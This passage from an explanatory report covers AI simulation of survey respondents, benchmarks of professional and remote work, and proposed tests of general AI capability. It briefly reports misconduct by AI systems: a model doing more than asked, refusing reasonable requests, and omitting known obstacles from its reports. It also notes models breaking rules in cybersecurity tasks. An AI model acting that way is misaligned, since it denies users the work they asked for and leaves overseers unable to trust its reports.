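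The closer a twin's answer came to the person's, the more accurate it was counted. If someone chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin was off by one step out of a possible six, so its accuracy was 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
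| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 was only slightly higher than the 0.734 scored by a model with no information about the person. The correlations are more informative because they show whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. A correlation of 0.20 implies that the twins' answers account for about 4 per cent of the variation among people (0.20² = 0.04). Peng and colleagues compare this correlation to the one between height and intelligence.

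Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, partly because they calculated them differently. For each person, they compared the agent's answers with the person's across many questions. Nearly everyone rates honesty above littering, so an agent that does the same will correlate well with anybody. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and compared answers across people, which removes whatever people have in common. This makes their measure better for judging whether a twin captures an individual.

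Peng and colleagues found that the twins were too much alike, relied on demographic stereotypes and behaved more rationally than people. They also represented some groups better than others and had ideological biases. In Park and colleagues' revision, agents given both interviews and survey answers overcame some of these problems. They agreed with the real person on 73 per cent of answers and with a generic simulation on 64 per cent, whereas agents given only demographic facts were closer to the generic simulation. So a model can capture something of a person's opinions if it has the right information about them, but there is much less evidence that it can predict what they would do.

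### Group averages

Many market researchers only want to know what share of customers would buy a product, so they don't need to imitate individuals. Errors about individuals may cancel out in an average, but only if they aren't all in the same direction. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the digital twins' average answer differed from the human average by a mean of 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers estimate that this is about as accurate as asking ten real people.

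Averages can also mislead about experimental results. In their 2024 paper, Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments, and effect sizes in agents and people had a correlation of 0.98. But that figure depends heavily on one experiment, which had a far larger effect than the others. Without it, the correlation is about 0.75. The agents also exaggerated effects. In a study of how power affects trust, the effect was 0.33 standard deviations in people and 2.97 in the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 still overstated effects by a median factor of 4.9, even with both the interviews and the survey answers. A researcher who used these simulations to plan a study would recruit too few people to detect the real effect.

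Models did better with European surveys. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measured the share of answers that would have to change for the simulated distribution to match the real one. On new questions, this share was only 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.7 per cent for Claude Opus 5. The researchers' own system, which can run on a laptop, was slightly worse on these questions, at 4.7 per cent, but about as accurate as the Claude models on opinion surveys. It predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for Opus 5 and 81 per cent for Opus 5.5. Even a demographic statistical model was correct 77 per cent of the time. A program can therefore reproduce a population's opinions quite well without having anything like those people's general ability.

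### Too good to be human

Most people can repeat back about seven digits, but the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256, as O'Grady (2025) reported for Science in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. They could also prompt it to give a reaction time of one millisecond, far faster than any person can respond. A model that never forgets a telephone number can't show a psychologist whether people remember one better in groups of three digits. Bowers concludes that researchers can't trust Centaur beyond its training data.

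Oh and Linzen (2026) describe the same problem in models of reading. Language models predict the next word better than people do, and they can recall exact words from many pages earlier. These abilities are useful in an assistant, but they make the model a worse guide to how people read.

A model can also make the same mistakes as people without having their abilities. Many children add ½ and ⅓ by adding the tops and the bottoms, and get ⅖. A program that always printed "⅖" for this sum would reproduce the error, but it couldn't count or learn the right method from a teacher, as the children can. Binz and colleagues cite a shared weakness of this sort as evidence that Centaur is human-like. In a study of economic games, people found it easier to predict the strategies of human players than those of artificial ones. Centaur likewise predicted 64 per cent of the human players' strategies but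 only 35 per cent of the artificial ones. This is a success for a model of human behaviour, but it would make Centaur a poor tool for predicting automated trading programs.

Centaur's training also made it much better at predicting people's choices, but not much more capable overall. Binz and colleagues report that it performed about as well as Llama on ordinary AI benchmarks, with improvements on some of them.

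## Can AI systems do the whole job of a remote worker?

Part of a remote worker's job is deciding what the task is and which documents it needs. A claims handler working from home may open a claim for water damage, find that it refers to an earlier one, and search old emails to learn what the company promised the customer. Her manager may ask for "a quick summary" but want to know whether to refuse payment. If she misreads the policy, she may notice because the figures look odd, and after three months she will know whose repair estimates to check. A tester could turn some of this work into separate questions with a marking scheme, but would first have to do part of the claims handler's job by defining each task and choosing its documents.

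When OpenAI launched GDPval, a test of professional tasks, in 2025, it acknowledged that most jobs are "more than just a collection of tasks that can be written down". Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* quotes this and describes work that such tests leave out, such as attending meetings and winning a client's trust over time. A drop-in remote worker would have to do those things too.

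### The arithmetic of reliability

Long jobs are hard partly because there are more chances to go wrong. Suppose a job takes 50 steps, an AI system gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and any mistake spoils the result. If the mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of finishing the job properly is

0.95^50 ≈ 0.08

or about 8 per cent. To finish half of such jobs, the system would have to get 98.6 per cent of its steps right.

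People make plenty of mistakes too, but they often catch them. If c is the share of its mistakes that the system notices and repairs in time, then

chance of finishing = (1 − 0.05 × (1 − c))^50

A system that repairs nine in ten of its mistakes will finish 78 per cent of the jobs, even if it makes as many mistakes as before. Language models do so well at programming partly because they can run a program, read the error message and try again. A model that sends a customer a letter promising too much gets no error message, and by the time the customer complains, it is too late to take the letter back.

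Mistakes aren't always independent. A system that misinterprets its assignment may carry out every later step correctly and still produce something useless, and checking the work against the same misinterpretation won't reveal the error.

For recurring work, an employer also cares whether a system succeeds every time. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test of finding and combining figures from real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. If every question were equally hard, that would mean about 91 per cent on a single attempt (0.91^5 ≈ 0.62). About one answer in eleven would then be wrong, and someone would need to check all of them.

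### GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and GDPx

Three well-known tests of professional work differ in how much of the job the testers do before the AI system starts.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system receives | a detailed prompt and reference files | a freelance project's brief and files | a simulated workplace to search |
| Tasks | 1,320 from 44 occupations | 240 projects | 206 in 11 fields |
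| Grading | professionals compare two versions blind | evaluators decide whether a client would accept the work | all-or-nothing or partial credit, depending on the field |
| Human comparison | a professional's version | the freelancer's version | none on the leaderboard |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025) | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) | 12.0% (Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026) |
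| Later score | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | 3.75% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experienced professionals turn their own work into tasks that took an expert about seven hours on average. The score is the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's version or called it a tie, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50 per cent. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the human expert graders agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time.

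Scores rose quickly. GPT-5 matched or beat the professionals in 38.8 per cent of comparisons, and by December 2025 GPT-5.2 did so in 70.9 per cent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. OpenAI called GPT-5.2 the first model to perform at or above the level of human experts on "well-specified" tasks. That qualification matters, because GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to less than half their length and it had to work out more of the context itself.

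OpenAI also said that GPT-5.2 produced its work more than 11 times as fast as the experts and at less than 1 per cent of the cost. Those figures leave out the time and cost of checking the work. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that if an expert reviewed each result from earlier models and redid the bad ones, using the models would cut time and cost by less than half. Experts judged about 3 per cent of GPT-5's failures to be catastrophic, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud.

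OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* compares 19 kinds of business department and finds a correlation of 0.34 between a department's gain on GDPval and the growth in its use of the strongest models. With only 19 departments, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance, and people may use a model more without giving it whole jobs. OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, from longer projects in consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a gain of 6.2 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on this test, but outsiders can't run it.

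*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, including animations, floor plans, video games and data dashboards. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Evaluators compared the AI system's files with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on about 6 of the 240.

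Many of the failures were mundane, such as corrupted files, truncated videos, or drawings of a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next. Most of the projects involve images, sound or three-dimensional models, which language models handle less well than text, so the index is little guide to how well they would do a claims handler's work. It also gives no credit for nearly finished projects. On the other hand, Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to the client or working in a team, and including them would probably have made the test harder. Claude Opus 4.5 later completed about 9 of the 240 projects, but it came out a year before GPT-6.2 Astra, so its score is not a fair guide to current models.

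GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, makes the system find its own information. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, complain that OpenAI designed GDPval before agents were in common use. In one GDPx finance task, a fund is buying about 62 per cent of a snack company for $880 million, and the system must find the relevant facts in some 2,000 files, as a junior employee would. Tasks have a default limit of eight hours. At launch, every model scored zero in law, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*.

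Artificial Analysis found a similar weakness with its AA-Briefcase test, in which the facts are scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages and transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model at the time, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3 per cent of tasks. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources, which is harder for an employer to spot.

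GDPx does not show that AI can do 12 per cent of remote work. Its scores are low partly because Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that the best models could solve less than a fifth of the time. The leaderboard has no human score, and an experienced lawyer given eight hours might also fail some of the legal tasks. The fields include chip design and quantitative trading but not insurance, government or property, which employ many ordinary office workers. Some models lost points because their safety filters blocked tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Some scores could also be too high, because the 14 companies that supplied the tasks sell training material to AI developers, who may have trained their models on similar tasks.

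Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra raised the record to 19.3 per cent within a month. Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 16.4 per cent. Most of Astra's lead came from one field, alignment, which tests whether a model keeps to its employer's rules. Astra scored 37.6 per cent in that field and Fable scored 9.3. The 11 fields have equal weight, so this difference accounts for (37.6 − 9.3) ÷ 11, or 2.6, of the 2.9 points between them. Much of the improvement came from health-care and insurance tasks, in which Astra asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. A virtual employee would need to do both. At the launch of GDPx, the models had broken at least one rule in 196 of 200 attempts at a set of cybersecurity tasks.

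### METR's time horizon

METR rates AI models by the length of task they can complete. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on software and research tasks that lasted from a few seconds to many hours, gave the same tasks to the models, and fitted a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

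Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which the formula gives a 50 per cent chance of success. Task length is measured in human working time, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in ten minutes.

The horizon for 80 per cent success is much shorter. In November 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that if a model ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon (log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5 ≈ 0.32). For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes. The gap METR estimated was wider, so the model must have failed some short tasks and completed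 some long ones for reasons other than length.

METR's human times are closer to those of a new employee than an experienced one, because METR mostly timed capable people who were new to the project. On a few tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. What METR counts as a five-hour task might therefore take an established employee an hour or less.

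By 2026 METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models reliably. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a margin of error from 6 to 98 hours, and later revised it to about 12. In May it gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that estimates above that length were unreliable. To locate the 50 per cent point, METR needs tasks that a model fails about as often as it completes, and it has too few that are long enough. Adding more is expensive because each one takes skilled people weeks of paid work.

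### Code that passes and code that colleagues accept

METR scores most of its tasks automatically, and this doesn't measure much of what colleagues care about. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project, to review 296 changes that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. It estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. Some were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some didn't properly solve the problem.

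The maintainers also rejected about a third of the original human fixes, which the projects had already adopted, so METR adjusted its estimate for the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency. It also warned against treating the result as a fundamental limit. The models had only one attempt, while a human programmer would have read the reviewer's comments and tried again. None of the models was newer than 2025.

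In an earlier METR study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38 per cent of 18 real programming tasks, but none of its work was ready to use. A programmer would have needed another 20 to 30 minutes to finish even the work that passed, adding things such as documentation and further tests. That was about a third of the time the whole task would have taken by hand.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

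Models have since completed some very large jobs. In 2026, one engineer used Anthropic's Claude to port Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, and the port took 11 days. A programmer translating 500 lines every working day would have needed more than four years.

The port is hard to reconcile with the view that models can manage only short tasks. But it was close to an ideal case for correcting mistakes, because the old program already defined what the new one should do, and Bun's large collection of tests could expose many of the differences. In the reliability formula, c would have been high. A claims handler working on a new claim has no earlier version to compare her answer with. The engineer, rather than the model, also chose the project, directed it and took responsibility for the result.

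Yet a company can employ fewer people because of AI even if AI can't do any one person's whole job. If one engineer with Claude can do what used to take a team, the rest of the team may lose their jobs.

AI companies have gone furthest in handing their own work to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings, so the exact figures may be unreliable, but only very large errors of judgement could explain the whole increase.

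OpenAI's figures, reported by Help Net Security in September, show that people intervened in more than half of its agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Two months later OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released with that rating, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defined that level as equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. This is quite close to the virtual employee that Jason Clinton predicted, at least in AI laboratories. They are unusually favourable places for it because their staff know the models' weaknesses and much of their work is code that a computer can test.

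### Solving a problem and grasping a request

GPT-6.2 Astra also shows how a model can get better at solving problems without becoming a better colleague. Early users with difficult mathematical and scientific problems were often delighted. One wrote that it had finished a mathematics project he had spent two months on with Claude Opus 5.5. Many others complained that it didn't understand what they wanted, did more than they had asked, or refused reasonable requests. Every, a company of about 30 people that tries new models on its own writing, design and programming, reported that none of its staff had gone back to Astra after trying it. When they asked it to build complete software, it tended to stop too soon.

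Kan and colleagues think that such complaints mostly reflect how unpleasant Astra is to work with, and that few of the people complaining give it problems hard enough to show its ability. Early reviews are a poor sample, and Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had more to do to make its new models "nice to work with". But an employer can't fully separate ability from manner, because a manager who asks for a summary and gets a brilliant analysis of something else still needs the summary.

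Some users got around the problem by explaining what they wanted to a different model, which then gave Astra narrowly defined parts of the work. Astra did well this way, but only because the other model had interpreted the request.

A supervisor also needs honest reports. In OpenAI's own tests, the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it knew about when it described its work. OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra to ask questions when the answer could change the result, according to Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra*. The complaints about its successor therefore suggest that the ability to understand requests doesn't necessarily improve along with problem-solving, even from one version of a model to the next, but they don't establish that language models lack this ability.

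### Learning on the job

New employees misunderstand requests too, but a manager corrects them, and after a few months they seldom need correcting. Using a language model doesn't change its network, so a correction made on Monday has no effect on Tuesday unless someone puts it into the text the model reads.

At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, listed continual learning first among the things AI systems still lacked, followed by planning over long periods and consistency. By consistency he meant that a system able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad shouldn't make elementary mistakes when someone words a question differently.

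Dwarkesh Patel made the fullest case in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He spent many hours trying to get language models to help with his own work, such as editing transcripts, and found them moderately good at it but unable to improve the way an employee would. In his view, people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they go. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes, which would not teach anyone to play however good the notes were.

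Patel's comparison is most convincing for skills that people can't put into words, and desk work depends less on those skills. A new claims handler, for example, would probably write herself a useful note such as "Always check this builder's estimates against last year's prices." Developers already give their models a similar ability. Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, has an experimental feature that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes when its working text becomes too long and look up earlier requirements and failed attempts.

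Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that models might not need to learn on the job as people do, because they have broad knowledge from training and can learn from their context, the text they can take into account at one time. A context of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. That is more than most new employees read in their first week, but it may be less than a claims handler sees in a year. A model can also miss the one sentence that matters in a document, even when the document is in its context.

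Frequent retraining could supply some of the rest. Developers now release new models every few months and can train each one on the successes and failures of the last. This would work better for knowledge that many customers share, such as a change in tax law, than for one insurer's internal practices. The insurer might not want to share those, and the developer might not think them worth a training run.

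Patel doesn't think the obstacle is permanent. In 2025 he expected AI to learn on the job as easily as a person by about 2032, and thought the effects could then be dramatic, because thousands of copies could each learn a different job and share what they had learned. If Amodei is right, much of that could happen sooner with better notes and longer contexts. The tests of professional work can't settle their disagreement, because GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and GDPx score each task separately. A system that had learned nothing from its first hundred assignments could score as well as one that had learned a great deal.

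## What would count as evidence of human-level general capability?

A test of general ability can't cover everything a person can do, so it has to use a limited set of tasks and rely on an argument that success on them would carry over to the rest. Researchers have proposed many such tests since Turing's, but none is generally accepted, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The proposals differ in what a system must do to pass, how a narrow system could exploit them, and what they leave out.

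### Making coffee and getting a degree

In 2007 Steve Wozniak doubted that a robot would ever be able to make coffee in a home it had never seen. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel et al., 2012) turned this into a detailed test. The robot starts at the front door of a home whose owner has no connection with the robot's makers. It has to knock, explain why it has come, find the kitchen and the coffee, make a cup to the owner's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it.

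A ten-year-old could make coffee in most homes after a week's practice. Adams and colleagues point out that this is hard for a robot because it has to find the problems as well as solve them. They accept that developers could build in a database of every coffee machine, but argue that kitchens vary so much that the only economical way to pass the test would be to give the robot general learning skills.

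People have misjudged which tasks require general capability before. *What is AGI?* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013) describes how Google mapped almost every American road in great detail before it built its driverless car, a shortcut that an AI researcher of the 1960s might not have imagined. A company could similarly train a robot on recordings from 100,000 kitchens and produce an impressive domestic robot that might be unable to do anything outside a kitchen. The test also leaves out nearly all office work, and a system without a body would fail it however capable it was.

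Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed a much longer test. He would accept that AGI existed when a robot could enrol at a university, take classes as human students do and get its degree. This would take years and involve many teachers who had not designed their courses for a machine.

A language model has probably read the textbooks already, so it could earn a degree without learning much. The developer could also choose a subject that suited its system, such as mathematics. And a degree doesn't show that a graduate can do a job. A related proposal from Adams and colleagues would test more of what happens in a classroom. An AI system would join a high-school class as a character on a screen, and researchers would study how it approached problems, survey its classmates about it and measure its effect on their learning.

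### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed in 2005 to test machines directly on jobs. To pass his employment test, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction they can do acceptably measures progress towards human-level AI. As examples, he chose 22 jobs from an American list of more than 1,500, including receptionist, roofer's helper, paralegal, dishwasher, tour guide and marriage counsellor (Nilsson, 2008, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science*).

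He expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too hard. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his answer: "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" People already do all those jobs. He also decided that machines need only be able to do the jobs, even if employers don't use them, because many jobs will disappear for other reasons, as buggy-whip making did.

The main weakness of the employment test is that machines could do a larger fraction of jobs without any one of them becoming more general. Engineers could build one machine to wash dishes, another to proofread and a third to guard a warehouse. Nilsson knew this and argued for building a single system that people could teach to do any of the jobs, but the test doesn't distinguish such a system from a set of specialized machines.

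A machine can also take over a job without having the abilities of the person who did it. A dishwasher sprays hot water around a closed box instead of washing each dish by hand, as a kitchen porter would. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that a new technology often transforms a whole process, so whether it has human-level abilities may have little to do with how useful it is.

MIRI suggests carrying out the employment test by giving machines a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence. This would be cheaper than employing them, but Davis warns that tests made for people can mislead when machines take them. A driving examiner, for example, doesn't check whether the candidate will recognise a child in a Halloween costume as a child.

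### Metaculus's four conditions

Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events. For Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), it needed a definition that someone could apply without much argument. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, lists four things that a single system must do:

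- pass a two-hour Turing test using text, images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose it
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions, when connected to suitable robotic equipment
- score at least 75 per cent on every subject in a public set of exam questions, and 90 per cent on average
- solve at least 90 per cent of a public set of interview-level programming problems, with one answer to each

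This list is more varied than most. The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or report on its progress with the car. This rule is meant to exclude a collection of separate programs, but a language model that handed the assembly to a specialised robot program and described what the robot was doing might satisfy the wording.

The conditions are also easier to prepare for than they seem. Developers have had the exam and programming questions for years, and they could practise on the specified model car. One success is enough for the Turing test and the car assembly. A robot that assembled the car correctly in 10 per cent of attempts would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 (1 − 0.9^20), and its makers could publish that attempt. The question can also resolve on a credible statement by the developers that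 their system meets the conditions. None of the four conditions requires the system to learn over weeks or do anyone's job, so a forecast date for this question doesn't predict when AI will replace remote workers.

### Ng's judge

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) argued that developers end up tuning their models to any test whose questions are fixed in advance. He proposed a "Turing-AGI test" in which a judge designs several days of work that someone could do on a computer with a web browser and video-calling software. The candidate, either an AI system or a skilled professional, isn't told in advance what the work will be. In Ng's example, the judge trains the candidate as a call-centre operator, then has it take calls and gives it feedback. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

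Ng's test is the closest of these proposals to the remote-worker claim. It requires the system to learn from instruction, and preparing for one known task won't help. But a developer can prepare for likely tasks, such as call-centre work, for which companies already sell AI systems. Ng doesn't specify how many judges or kinds of work there should be, and a system that passed one judge's test would have shown only that it could do one job for a few days. The test also leaves out physical work and is too short to show whether a system improves with months of experience.

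### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. Brundage would need to be about 91 per cent confident of winning to expect to break even (20,000 ÷ 22,000).

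Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list the tasks as follows, here slightly shortened:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters and their motives.
2. Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer similar questions, going beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, as good as those in the New York Times, without obvious fabrications.
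4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description or by talking to a non-expert, without just joining existing libraries together.
7. Write Pulitzer-quality books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
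8. Write Oscar-quality screenplays, with little or no human involvement.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-quality scientific discoveries, with little or no human involvement.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. (The system must succeed with all of 20 papers from different fields.)

They think ordinary adults could do the first four tasks, the next two require experts, and the last four would test the limits of the most able people. They agree that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

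The bet has rules against using ten separate systems. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but only with modest resources, which Marcus and Brundage suggest should mean about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the outcome, and may take months. These rules are sensible, but ten person-weeks is enough time to build a lot of specialised software, and developers have known the tasks since 2024.

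The threshold is both too demanding and too lenient. As a commenter on the bet pointed out, some of the tasks require more than human-level generality, since hardly any human could write a Pulitzer-quality book. Yet a system could win the bet for Brundage by doing the other eight tasks even if it couldn't follow a film or a novel, which ordinary adults do for fun. The list has no tasks that involve working with colleagues for weeks, and Marcus and Brundage deliberately excluded physical tasks. The tasks come from Marcus's earlier essays and aren't a random sample of what people do, so eight successes out of ten wouldn't mean that the system could do 80 per cent of what people do.

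### AGI in a contract

OpenAI and Microsoft had a financial reason to define AGI. Under a clause in their agreement, Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology lasted until AGI arrived, so OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft could gain by disputing it. The programmer Simon Willison, who has traced the clause's history, quotes a report that tied AGI to the ability to generate the profits to which OpenAI's early investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Documents OpenAI had given investors put those profits at about $100 billion.

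Profit is poor evidence of generality, even though it is easy to measure. Google's parent company made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, but that doesn't show that its search engine had human-level intelligence. A general system could also earn very little if competitors offered equally good ones at low prices.

On 28 October, Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. This was an improvement because neither company could decide the matter in its own favour. But TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* notes how little the announcement revealed about the panel. The announcement covered the panel in a single sentence and specified no test for the experts to apply. Their verdict also mattered less than before, since the same agreement gave Microsoft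 rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any developed after AGI.

The arrangement seems to have lasted only six months. Willison described the AGI clause as "now deceased" on 27 April 2026, so neither the profit figure nor the panel still seems to apply.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In their 2026 framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell and colleagues instead propose testing the abilities that people use in all kinds of work. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

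Testers would give the AI system and a large sample of adults the same private tasks, with several tasks in varied formats for each of the ten faculties. They would then calculate the percentage of adults the system outperformed on each faculty, and an independent organisation would check the tasks and results. A system below the median on any faculty would probably struggle with some ordinary tasks, while one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many situations.

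Reporting ten separate results prevents a strength in mathematics from hiding a failure of memory. But a developer might train a system for the types of task that psychologists use to test attention or planning. Burnell and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how each faculty affects performance in real work, and that a company should test a system on the work it will do. Their profile would therefore be more useful for explaining why a system failed at a job than for proving that it could do one.

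Testers can't yet draw up a full profile because existing benchmarks have gaps. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework in March 2026, they also launched a public competition to fill those gaps.

### What strong evidence would require

The weaknesses of these proposals suggest eight conditions for a better test.

People independent of the developer should choose the tasks after the developer has finished the system. Ng's judge comes closest to this. If a developer knows the tasks years ahead, success partly reflects how much the developer spent on them. Independence matters because developers, investors and customers may all have a financial stake in the result, as OpenAI and Microsoft did.

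The examiners should also state the range of tasks they choose from, and it should be wide. Nilsson's list of jobs is a good model because anyone can see that it includes roofing and leaves out raising children. Without a stated range, supporters can overstate the breadth of a system's success, and critics can always say that the examiners left out the important part.

A single system should perform all the tasks used as evidence. Adams and colleagues warn that developers could otherwise pass a long list of tasks with a "big switch statement", a simple program that identifies each task and sends it to a specialised system. Achievements by different systems also can't be combined as evidence for one of them. The AGI Society points out that the OpenAI model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was internal, so the proof doesn't show what GPT-6 Astra can do. A system may still have specialised parts,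 as the human brain does, but it should itself select which to use.

Nobody should prepare the system for a particular task. Adams and colleagues compared adapting IBM's Watson to a new field with performing brain surgery on a person each time they faced a new kind of work. In their view, a system may change a great deal over time if it makes the changes itself, without a programmer. General training before the test is fair, because people go to school too. But a developer who knows the task shouldn't add examples, instructions or tools that a human newcomer wouldn't get.

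People should attempt the same tasks as the AI system under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues specify the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. Without human scores for comparison, a low score might mean only that the task was unreasonable, and a high score only that it was easy. For the virtual human claim, the most useful comparison is with people who do the work for a living, or with newcomers if the task involves learning the work.

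The examiners should count every attempt, not just the best, because an employer would have to deal with the bad results too. Burnell and colleagues warn that a system's results can vary wildly when it repeats the same task, especially if the task has several steps.

Some tasks should require learning over several weeks. An examiner could put the system in an insurance office with unfamiliar rules, have a manager correct its mistakes, and check in the sixth week whether it still made the mistakes she had corrected in the first. It could keep notes or change its own neural network, as long as it improved about as much as a new employee would. Tests such as GDPval can't measure this kind of learning because they score each task separately.

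Finally, the examiners should report the cost, including the time of anyone who supervised the system or selected its best work. A system that needs $10,000 of computing to answer a routine email can't replace an office worker in practice, even if it has the ability. The time people spend helping the system also indicates how much of its apparent ability comes from them.

Some of these conditions conflict. Tests that last for weeks are expensive, so examiners will want to run fewer of them, but covering a wide range of tasks requires a large sample.

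### How much 59 successes would prove

Suppose the examiners draw 59 tasks at random from their stated range and the system passes all of them. If it could really pass only 95 per cent of the tasks in that range, the chance of this happening would be

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

or just under 5 per cent. With a lower true pass rate, the chance would be smaller still. The examiners can therefore say, at the conventional 95 per cent level of confidence, that the system passes at least 95 per cent of tasks in the range. They need 59 because a run of 58 successes would have a chance of 5.1 per cent. If they allow one failure, they need 93 tasks, and to support a pass rate of 99 per cent with no failures they need 299.

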